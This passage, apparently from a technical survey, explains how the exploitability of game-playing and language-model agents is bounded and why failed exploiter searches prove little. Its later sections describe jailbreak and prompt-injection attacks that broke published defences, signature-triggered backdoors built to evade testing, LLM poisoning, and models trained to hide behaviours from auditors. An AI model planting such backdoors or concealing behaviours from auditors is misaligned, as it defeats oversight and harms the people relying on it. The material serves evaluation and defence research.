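Some language models also beat Solly when shown the moves Solly would consider in their place. Each model played 200 rounds in this mode, which gives a standard error of about \$7 per 100 rounds. If seven models had no real edge, the best of them would still finish more than \$9 per 100 rounds ahead on average, so a single winning model would not be good evidence of a further weakness in Solly.

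Computing an exact value for the two-player game looks feasible. The game has 18 possible bids and about 24 million possible bidding sequences, counting the option to bid again after a challenge. The Liar's Dice game that exp-a-spiel handles in 11 seconds has about 1 million sequences. All bids are public in both games, so a similar program might take several minutes.

### Taking the best of three learners

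*Mean-Field Diffuser* reports estimates for populations of up to 10,000 identical agents. Exploitability here is what one agent could gain by changing its policy while all the others keep theirs. The study trains three kinds of exploiter (PPO, a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, and a learner that looks only one step ahead) and reports the highest score. At the largest population, the estimates for its own method are below 0.02 in two benchmarks and below 0.05 in the third. These are fractions of a theoretical maximum that is larger than anything an agent could earn over the planning horizon, so 0.02 isn't necessarily small.

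The study calls its estimate a tight lower bound on the true value, but the best of several learners can fall well short of a best response if they share the same limits. LBR and ISMCTS-BR won similar amounts against the reproduction of Slumbot, but CDBR won considerably more.

*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) avoids this problem in its experiments on agents spreading out through rooms by computing the best response exactly with dynamic programming. This is possible because a single agent faces an ordinary planning problem once the population's behaviour is fixed. The paper distinguishes this true best response from one learned with DQN, which it notes is the common approach in the field.

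The same check would be even easier in the Ising model benchmark from *Mean-Field Diffuser*, where each agent chooses once between two values and earns more when its neighbours choose the same one. If the others' policies are fixed, the best response is whichever value has the higher expected reward, so comparing the two expected rewards would show how tight the learned bound is.

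## Methods that bound exploitability from above

An upper bound on exploitability has to cover every possible opponent, because one exploiter's winnings don't limit what another could win. In rock-paper-scissors, checking always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors is enough, since any other opponent's expected winnings are a weighted average of those three. An exact best-response calculation also covers every opponent, but it is infeasible in the largest games. The alternatives are to derive a bound from how the policy was computed, or to assume that the opponent wins as much as possible in every unexamined part of the game.

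### From regret to exploitability

Suppose two players meet for $T$ rounds and may change their policies after each one. Player 1's average regret is how much more per round the best single policy would have won against the same opponents:

$$R_1=\max_{\pi_1'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2^t)-u_1(\pi_1^t,\pi_2^t)\big].$$

Let $\bar\pi_2$ be player 2's average policy, which picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and plays that round's policy for a whole game. Any fixed policy earns the same on average against $\bar\pi_2$ as it did over the $T$ rounds. The first part of $R_1$ is therefore what a best response wins from $\bar\pi_2$. The same reasoning applies to player 2. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs from the actual rounds cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss:

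$$R_1+R_2=u_1(b_1(\bar\pi_2),\bar\pi_2)+u_2(\bar\pi_1,b_2(\bar\pi_1))=\text{NashConv}(\bar\pi).$$

If both regrets are at most $r$, NashConv is at most $2r$ and exploitability is at most $r$. For example, regrets of 0.03 and 0.01 give a NashConv of 0.04 and an exploitability of 0.02. The result covers only the average policies, and the last round's policies can be much more exploitable.

Calculating regret exactly takes a best response, so this helps only if there is a cheaper way to limit regret. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which keeps a table with a separate regret for each action at every information state. They proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum, over information states, of the largest positive regret at each one. They also proved that

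$$R_i\le\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the player's number of information states and $A$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker each player has six information states and two actions, and payoffs run from −2 to 2. After a million rounds the bound is $4\times6\times\sqrt2/1{,}000$, so the average policies are exploitable for at most 0.034 chips per hand.

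The formula's bound is far too loose in larger games. Zinkevich and colleagues ran 2 billion rounds on a simplified form of limit hold'em with 57 million information states. Their rounds sampled the cards, but even for full rounds the bound would be about 53,000 big blinds per hand, although a player can lose at most 24. The measured exploitability within the simplified game was 0.0022. They also proved a tighter bound specific to poker. For a policy that fits in a table, an exact best response usually gives a much better figure, as it did for Cepheus.

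### When a neural network replaces the table

Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, replaced the table with a neural network that predicts regrets, so that the algorithm can generalise to situations it has never visited. Their method, Deep CFR, has a regret bound too, but as $T$ grows the bound approaches

$$4\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{A\,\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$$

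instead of zero. Here $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ limits how far the network's mean squared error exceeds the lowest error that any predictor could achieve. More rounds do not shrink this term.

One test game was a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. It has over a billion information states, and the network had 98,948 parameters. If each player has half a billion information states with three actions, and payoffs are scaled to a range of 1, the network's squared error would have to be within about $8\times10^{-24}$ of the minimum to guarantee a regret of at most 0.01. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so training could not reach that precision. The minimum error is also unknown, so $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ cannot be measured directly.

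The link between regret and exploitability still holds for the policies that Deep CFR plays during training, but Deep CFR has no table from which to compute their regret reliably. The final policy may also be a second network trained to imitate the average of those policies, which adds its own error.

Later work refined how these bounds depend on prediction error. *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms* (2019) extends the analysis to a larger family of algorithms and finds that the error's effect depends on the algorithm. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright, 2019) derives exploitability bounds for several ways of turning predicted regrets into action probabilities. In its experiments, the usual rule, which ignores negative regrets, worked better when the prediction error was small, while an exponential rule could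 work better when it was large. These results help in choosing an algorithm, but a numerical guarantee still requires a limit on the network's error.

### DeepStack's theorem

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network that values positions beyond DeepStack's look-ahead tree always has an error below $e$, and each solve uses $T$ rounds of CFR, the resulting policy is exploitable for less than

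$$k_1e+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. The supplement to their paper gives a more detailed version. After $d$ further solves during a game, exploitability is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,e.$$

The constant $k$ is the product of the payoff range, the number of information states in the look-ahead tree, and $\sqrt A$. The constant $j$ is the number of positions where the network takes over. DeepStack used 1,000 iterations per solve, or 2,000 in the last betting round.

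Putting real numbers into the formula shows how loose it is. At the first decision of a hand, a player can hold 1,326 different hands and DeepStack considers five actions. With 200 big blinds each, payoffs span 400. Counting only this one decision, the $k$ term is

$$\frac{400\times1{,}326\times\sqrt5}{\sqrt{1{,}000}}\approx37{,}500\text{ big blinds per hand},$$

almost 200 times the whole stack. The network term is no better. The first look-ahead tree ends when three public cards appear, which can happen in 22,100 ways for each betting sequence. If the network's errors added up to only 0.01 big blinds at each of those positions, a single betting sequence would contribute 221 big blinds to the bound.

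The real value of $e$ is also unknown. It must bound the error in every position the solver might evaluate, summed over all the opponent's possible hands. Moravčík and colleagues measured average losses of 0.026 and 0.034 of the pot for the two main networks on held-out random positions, but these averages don't limit the worst-case error. The target values in those tests were also approximate, computed with betting restricted to pot-sized and all-in bets.

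The theorem also doesn't cover the program that played the matches, because its look-ahead trees are sparse and, between decisions, it carries forward values from self-play instead of the best-response values used in the proof. The self-play values generally gave less exploitable policies in preliminary tests on smaller games, but nobody has proved that they are safe.

The theorem shows that DeepStack's basic method is sound, meaning that a good enough network and enough computation can bring its exploitability as close to zero as desired. Simpler ways of solving part of a game do not have this property.

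### Solving endgames separately

A poker program can be improved by keeping its precomputed policy for the early rounds and solving the last round when play reaches it. The program uses Bayes' rule to work out which hands each player is likely to hold, then solves the endgame as a separate game. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that this can produce highly exploitable play, even if the early policy and the endgame solution are both exact equilibria.

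Their example is rock-paper-scissors played in sequence. Player 1 chooses, then player 2 chooses without seeing that move. The endgame is player 2's turn. If player 1 follows the equilibrium and picks each move a third of the time, every reply earns 0 on average, so every reply solves the endgame. The solver may return "always rock". This policy has an exploitability of 0 within the endgame and 1 in the full game, where player 1 can switch to paper.

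Ganzfried and Sandholm also give a condition under which the method is safe. Suppose every policy that is exploitable for more than $\varepsilon$ in the full game is also exploitable for more than $\delta$ by an opponent who deviates only within the endgame. Then solving the endgame to within $\delta$ guarantees an exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ in the full game. They call the result "somewhat trivial", and checking the condition in poker would be difficult. Their endgame solver still did significantly better against the strongest programs from the 2013 poker competition, but match results cannot rule out high exploitability in the full game.

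DeepStack's method avoids the problem by tracking how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. When it solves the rest of the game, it looks for a policy that keeps the opponent from winning more than that amount with any hand. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the limit would be 0 whichever move the opponent had chosen. The solver would reject "always rock" because an opponent who had chosen paper would win 1.

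### Certificates from part of the game tree

An upper bound on exploitability can sometimes be proved without examining the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, explore part of the game tree and bound the payoff of each unexplored branch from below and above. They then calculate best responses, assuming that the exploiter receives the most favourable payoff within these bounds in every unexplored branch. No opponent can do better than this, so the result is an upper bound.

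Let $\beta^*(\pi_2)$ be the most player 1 could win from $\pi_2$ when every unexplored branch pays player 1's upper limit. Let $\alpha^*(\pi_1)$ be the least that $\pi_1$ could earn against a best response when every such branch pays player 1's lower limit. Then

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)\le\beta^*(\pi_2)-\alpha^*(\pi_1).$$

The explored tree and the two policies together form a certificate. Checking it takes time proportional to the size of the explored part.

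Suppose an exploiter has ten possible first moves in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. A researcher has explored nine of them and found that the exploiter can win at most 0.1 from the victim after any of these. With no information about the tenth, the upper bound on the exploiter's winnings is 1. If the rules limit the payoff after the tenth move to 0.05, the bound falls to 0.1 without further exploration. A branch that the victim rarely enters also has little effect on the bound. If the victim chooses it with probability 0.001, even the maximum payoff there adds only 0.001.

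Some kinds of game have small certificates. In a game without chance or hidden information, a certificate for one player needs only one move for that player in each position, plus all of the opponent's replies. A game with ten options per move and ten moves in total has $10^{10}$ possible endings, but each player's half of the certificate needs only about $10^5$ of them. Schmid gives alpha-beta pruning, a standard chess-search technique, as an example of how to produce such certificates. Games in which players learn little during play also have small approximate certificates.

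Some games have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm's example is repeated matching pennies in which only one player sees the other's past choices. A certificate with a small margin of error for this game must contain almost the entire game tree. Even when a small certificate exists, it can be hard to find, because an algorithm without guidance may explore the relevant branch last.

The algorithm starts with only the first position. It solves the explored tree twice, once with each set of limits, and then expands the unexplored branches that players would enter if both were optimistic about them. It stops when no such branches remain. The table shows how much of each game it explored before proving that its policies were an exact equilibrium, and how much of the tree the final proof needed.

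| Game | Positions | Explored | Needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, no hidden information | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, random prize order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks, unlimited raises | 3.6 million up to 12 raises in a row | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The Leduc game is infinite because players can keep raising forever, but the algorithm solved it without searching beyond 12 consecutive raises. It also generally explored a smaller share of larger games.

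These results are less useful for testing an existing policy, because the algorithm could choose policies that are easy to certify. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest certificate for a given policy.

In a companion paper, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) remove the need to know the game's chance probabilities or to jump to arbitrary positions. Their method only plays complete games in a simulator, estimates the chance probabilities from the observed play, and widens the payoff limits to allow for sampling error. The resulting bound holds with high probability rather than certainty and tightens at a rate of $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ after $t$ games. They prove that no method can improve on that rate.

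The extra margin can be large. For a single chance event with 52 outcomes, 10,000 observations still leave an allowance of about 5% of the payoff range on either side. In experiments on a Goofspiel game with 54,421 positions and a Leduc game with 166,366, the method found non-trivial bounds on NashConv after fewer games than there are positions, but "non-trivial" only means below the full payoff range, which is 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc.

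### Low exploitability within a pool of strategies

Many training methods for large games keep a pool of strategies for each player. Double oracle methods find an equilibrium between the two pools, add each player's best response to that player's pool, and repeat. They can measure how much opponents from the pool can exploit the current mixture, but this is not an upper bound on its exploitability in the full game.

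Rock-paper-scissors is again an extreme case. If both pools contain only rock, neither player can gain by switching within the pool, so the restricted exploitability is 0. The full-game exploitability is 1, because paper always beats rock. If paper is added to both pools, the restricted equilibrium is to always play paper, and the two values are still 0 and 1. The full-game exploitability falls to 0 only once scissors is added too.

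Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, write the relationship as

$$\text{NashConv}_{\text{full}}=\text{NashConv}_{\text{pool}}+\varepsilon_{\text{disc}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{disc}}$ is how much more the players could gain by using strategies outside the pools. Their algorithm gives each new strategy the weight it would have earned had it been available from the start. They prove that the pool term shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{k/T}$, where $k$ is the size of the larger pool, provided that the total cost of adding strategies grows no faster than $k$. Their measurements support this condition, but the theorem does not limit $\varepsilon_{\text{disc}}$. Measuring that term takes an exact best response, which they could compute because their test games were small.

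In large games, double oracle methods usually train the new strategies by reinforcement learning. If training finds no improvement, $\varepsilon_{\text{disc}}$ may be zero or, as in any failed search for an exploiter, the learner may have missed a winning strategy.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies network attackers and defenders whose payoffs can only be estimated by simulation. The standard bound on exploitability is twice the largest payoff error for any pair of strategies. The paper's bounds weight each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium policy uses the strategy involved, which made them four to six times tighter in tests. The paper also gives a certificate that uses only simulated payoffs. Its guarantee is similarly limited, covering only attackers and defenders in the finite pools, so a new kind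 of attack could still do better.

An abstraction restricts the opponent in the same way. This is why the full-cards poker program could appear hard to exploit when opponents were limited to its own four actions, yet lose heavily to opponents who used other bet sizes.

### Trained networks in Go and no-limit poker

No one appears to have published a useful upper bound on the exploitability of a trained network in a game the size of Go or no-limit hold'em. Certificates would be far too large. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, and even in the favourable case for a game without hidden information, a certificate would have to cover about the square root of that number, or $10^{85}$. Regret and network-error bounds grow with the number of information states or look-ahead positions, and they need worst-case error limits that nobody can currently supply.

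The rules of a game always give a trivial upper bound on exploitability, which is enough when a policy is highly exploitable. For example, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits lies between about 0.95, the cyclic adversary's average payoff, and the maximum of 1. For DeepStack, LBR gave no positive lower bound and the stack size gives an upper bound of 200 big blinds per hand, so its exploitability is only proven to lie between 0 and 200,000 mbb/h.

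## What a failed search shows about a deployed agent

For an agent in a very large game, the best available evidence of robustness is usually that researchers trained exploiters against it and none of them won. Someone might use that result to support any of these claims:

- No exploit exists.
- A particular search method, with a particular budget, cannot find one.
- The opponents that the agent will meet will not find one.

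A failed search cannot prove that no exploit exists, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. It is evidence mainly about the method and budget that the researchers used. Even with the same method and budget, another run might succeed, because training an exploiter involves luck. If eight independent runs fail, the chance that a ninth would succeed could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%.

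The games within a run do not count as separate trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers a template for reporting failed attacks on language models, in which evaluators must state whether a trial is a single prompt or a whole attack campaign. In those terms, an exploiter that loses 100,000 test games counts as one failed campaign.

A claim about future opponents also requires comparing those opponents with the tester. Tseng and colleagues define robustness for Go programs partly through such comparisons. They want a program to avoid losing blunders that a human would not make, and any adversary that beats it to take a lot of compute to train. A program could meet both standards and still have an exploitability above zero.

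### Whether a generic attack counts

One view is that a failed search is real evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, especially when the tester has more access and compute than any attacker. A developer can run the agent on any position, play millions of games against it and restart from wherever the exploiter gets stuck, none of which a stranger on a public server can do. If the developer's exploiter still fails, a weaker opponent will probably fail too. Making attacks harder is also worthwhile when most attackers won't put in much effort.

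The opposing view is that only attacks designed for the agent at hand count. It comes largely from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued for it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Standard attacks follow the classifier's gradient, which indicates how each small change to the input would affect the output. Some defences made these attacks fail by making the gradient useless, but the adversarial examples still existed, and attacks that worked around the gradient found them.

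*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden content, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that repeatedly propose a prompt, score the result and improve the next attempt, and chose the attack most likely to work against each defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

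A test of a defence called MELON gives a rough idea of how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy task to check for injected instructions. An automated attack beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

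Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They assume an attacker with a lot of compute and set aside how hard each defence is to break, so their results mainly refute claims that no exploit exists. They also acknowledge that some of the filters they defeated are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

An exploiter trained against a frozen victim adapts somewhat to that victim, because it learns from their games. But researchers still choose its actions, network and curriculum, and a generic choice can rule out the winning attack. The limit of four actions did this with the full-cards poker program, and more compute would not have helped. The argument from superior resources is therefore strong only if the search could have used those resources to find the kinds of flaw that matter.

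### How much a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Choose a level of exploitability that counts as a serious flaw, and let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the agent has one. Let $d$ be the search's detection power, which is the probability that it finds a serious flaw if there is one. Assume that it never reports a flaw that isn't there, which is nearly true if the exploiter has to win a long, fresh match. After a failed search, the probability of a serious flaw is

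$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before the search, that the agent has a serious flaw. If the search would catch such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If it would catch one only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.40/0.90, or 44%. The two searches could produce identical reports, with the same number of games and the same narrow margin of error.

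| Detection power | Remaining probability, prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

What a failed search shows also depends on how likely a serious flaw seemed beforehand. Tseng and colleagues found a serious flaw in every defended Go program they attacked, so someone testing a similar program might reasonably start with a probability well above 50% that it has one.

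Repeating a weak search helps only if the repeats fail for different reasons. Five independent searches with a power of 20% each have a combined power of 67%, and if all five fail, a 50% prior probability of a serious flaw falls to 25%. If each search instead has a 40% chance of finding one kind of serious flaw and no chance of finding another, equally likely kind, its power is still 20%, but five failures lower the probability only to 35%, and no number of repeats brings it below 33%. The exploiters that failed against later chess networks for lack of a reward signal may be an example, since repeating the same training would not have supplied one.

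### Measuring detection power with planted weaknesses

Researchers can estimate a search's detection power by planting known weaknesses in copies of an agent and counting how many the search finds. In Go, they might make a copy play badly whenever a rare arrangement of stones appears. Because they know the rule, they can write an exploiter to check that the flaw is serious. They then give the copy to a search team that does not know the weakness.

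Suppose the team's search finds 18 of 20 planted flaws. Its estimated power, the chance that it finds a flaw that is present, is 90%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If the team initially thought the real agent had a 50% chance of containing such a flaw, and the search then found none, that chance would fall to between 1% and 24%.

Audits of language models show that a respectable-looking test can have very low power. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a model does better on the published version of a benchmark than it should. In simulated audits of 200 questions with a planted advantage of ten percentage points, the full decision rule detected the advantage in 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. A simpler rule, using only the main confidence interval, detected it in 96% and 100%. A clean result from the rule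 with 5% power would lower a 50% prior probability of such an advantage only to about 49%.

Power also depends on the size of the flaw, so a single figure for detection power means little without the flaw size it refers to. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method for finding types of question on which a language model makes unusually many errors. In simulations with a background error rate of 40%, the error rate within a planted pattern had to rise by at least 36 percentage points for the method to confirm the pattern about 80% of the time. On one benchmark, it had to rise by 46 or 47 points.

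The planted flaws also have to resemble the flaws that training produces. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as excessive deference to the user, and not to admit to them. The success of their audits varied greatly with the training method. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, and more adversarial training made auditing harder. A team that had planted behaviours only through documents would have overestimated its chance of finding behaviours trained in other ways. The auction calibration has a similar limitation, because it planted its flaws by mixing in random bids.

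For Go, researchers could instead test a new search method on a real flaw. They could run it from scratch against a KataGo network from before the cyclic attack was known and see whether it finds that attack. The test would be fair only if they had not designed the method with the attack in mind.

Measuring power can show that testing is hopeless for very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million independent trials, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure. The template in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls for evaluators to state when testing is hopeless and to list the other evidence they are relying on.

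### Weaknesses built to be undetectable

A model can have a flaw that no feasible search would find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, for example to the last digits of the amount requested.

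One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature. If so, it gives whatever output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only query the two models cannot feasibly find any input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature.

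Someone who reads the altered model's weights might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give further constructions for two simple types of model, random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Even a tester with the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell the result from an honestly trained model, if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. So a classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though a small change to any input can change the classifier's output.

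The signature construction would also work in a game. A Go program could check whether its opponent's opening moves encode a valid signature, and play to lose if they do. Its exploitability would be maximal, because a best response is defined without any limit on computation. But an exploiter would have practically no chance of finding a valid signature during training, so detection power would be close to zero and a failed search would leave a 50% prior almost unchanged.

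These constructions need a trainer who hides the flaw on purpose. KataGo's flaws arose by accident, and researchers found them with a fraction of the compute used to train it. Some dishonest trainers are also limited in what they can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

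However, Kaneko's defender already has examples labelled as triggers. The result does not make an ordinary search more likely to succeed, because a tester who has never seen the backdoor in use has no such examples. When the trainer is not trusted, overseeing the training can provide better evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure.

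### Testing with the exploiter used in training

Some training methods include a search for exploiters. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses learned best responses to estimate how exploitable its policies are. It trains the policies to minimise that estimate and the best responses to increase it. In one version, a neural network takes the current policies as input and outputs a response for each player. In the other, each player has several candidate responses and the method uses whichever scores best.

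Training a policy against an approximate exploiter is a reasonable way to look for an equilibrium when exact best responses take too much computation. But researchers who then use the same kind of exploiter to measure the finished policy will tend to overstate its robustness. Suppose a policy starts with ten serious flaws and this kind of exploiter can find six. Training removes those six, so the final test finds nothing, although four flaws remain. A planted-weakness test on the original policy might have put the exploiter's power at 60%, but its power against the remaining flaws is zero.

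The exploiters can also stop improving during training. Martin and Sandholm found that in some games one candidate response beat all the others every time, so the others were never used and didn't learn. They fixed this by letting every candidate learn, with more weight on the better ones.

Nasr and colleagues found the same overstatement in defences trained on known attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prompt injections, and their search raised it to 96%. In Go, victims that had learned to beat every earlier adversary in their series still lost to new ones. A better final test uses an exploiter that played no part in training and differs from the training exploiters in its algorithm, starting network and available actions. Developers can use that exploiter for only one final test, because once they change the agent in response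 to the result, the exploiter has become part of the training.

### Exploiters trained against language models

Recent studies have trained exploiters against language models in small games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide coins over several rounds. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, then simultaneously propose how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take everything.

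The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to exploit a frozen copy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The exploiter did badly for about 50 training steps and then pulled ahead, so the researchers would have recorded a failed search if they had stopped after 50 steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for more coins on that basis, and the larger model accepted. The reported curve is an average over three runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

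Piche and colleagues then tested agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect the other player's interests. These agents cooperate with cooperative opponents and retaliate against greedy ones. Across eight runs, exploiters trained with the same algorithm failed to take advantage of them and learned to cooperate instead. This failure is more informative because of the earlier success against GPT-OSS-120B, which shows that the search can find at least one kind of weakness. But the exploiters and the agents were all built on the same Qwen model, so they may overlook the same strategies. Piche and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee.

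Poor tuning can also cause a search to fail. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers. They tested every seller in 1,152 negotiations with two other buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, on a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract. With the same learning rate for every size, training improved the largest seller by 0.078 and the smallest, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, by 0.001. With three times the learning rate and about half as many training steps, the smallest model scored 0.036 higher than it had at the original rate, so its first result did not show that a model this small cannot learn the task.

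At ten times the original rate, the smallest seller scored 0.050 above its untrained version, but the gain came mostly from the GPT buyer. The seller may have learned habits of the GPT models it trained against, as an exploiter should. A developer would need to train a seller against a Claude buyer to find out how exploitable that buyer is.

The reward can also mislead a search. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a pilot study with GPT-4.1 as the training opponent, found that reinforcement learning biased its negotiators towards closing deals. An exploiter with this bias might accept poor terms from a buyer, even if a more patient opponent could exploit that buyer.

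*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses a much simpler search. Six models play a version of matching pennies in which the row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch. The row player gets a larger prize for matching on "top", but at equilibrium should still choose top half the time. When that prize was eight times the base amount, models that reasoned without a randomising tool chose top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. The payoffs imply that a column player who always chose "right" against these models would earn 30% to 33% more than at equilibrium.

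Foster then gave the models a random number generator and looked for the opponent's best reply to each prompt, using half of each model's answers to choose the reply and the other half to score it. The opponent's gains ranged from about 4% to 14% against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5. The search found no detectable gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

The search had much less data on Haiku and Luna. Foster collected only ten answers per prompt from the commercial models, so the opponent had to choose its reply after seeing five. If a model chose top 60% of the time, the opponent would choose the wrong reply 32% of the time. In the version with the smallest prize, it would then capture only 37% of the available gain on average. The search's failure to exploit Haiku and Luna is therefore decent evidence that they have no large bias, but weak evidence against a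 small one.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that its 30-billion-parameter buyer bargained better than several leading models and still performed well against sellers with hostile personas. Such sellers do not learn from their losses, so this test is closer to the fixed attacks that Nasr and colleagues criticise than to a trained exploiter.

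### What changes in deployment

All these tests measure a fixed policy, but many deployed agents change. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models in repeated games. One player, an ordinary learner, updated its policy after every 20 rounds. The other, called a shaper, trained to maximise its total reward across several of those updates, so it could learn to influence what its opponent learned.

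| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In matching pennies, the opponent's updates led it to a policy that lost almost every round, although it could have broken even on average by choosing at random. Testing the opponent before it met the shaper would not have revealed this. Developers of an agent that keeps learning would have to repeat the search after every update, or let the agent update while the exploiter trains.

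Memory causes a related problem even if the weights never change. In another of Foster's experiments, models had to choose between two options with equal probability, ten times in a row, and could see their earlier choices. Five of the six models chose the named option 49% to 55% of the time, but they did it by switching options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win 0.6 to 0.98 per round on average after the first. Tests of an agent with memory therefore need to cover whole sequences of encounters and use an exploiter that can also remember them.

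With more than two parties, an agent can face opponents who work together. In three-player Liar's Poker, Dewey and colleagues tested Solly against only one exploiter at a time. Two exploiters who secretly shared their digits might win more than a single exploiter could. In online markets, one attacker can also pose as many participants. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks in commerce between AI agents, lists fake identities and coordinated price manipulation among the threats.

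*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a search for attacks on a simulated market. The researchers wrote six versions of a prompt for hostile agents, using the failures of each version to write the next. An early version had little effect because honest agents trusted the public record of trades over unsupported claims. The last version told the hostile agents to cite real trades, invent stories about the traders' motives and flood the market with useless offers. This version reduced the honest agents' average payoff by 13.3%. If the researchers had stopped at the early version, the market would have looked robust.

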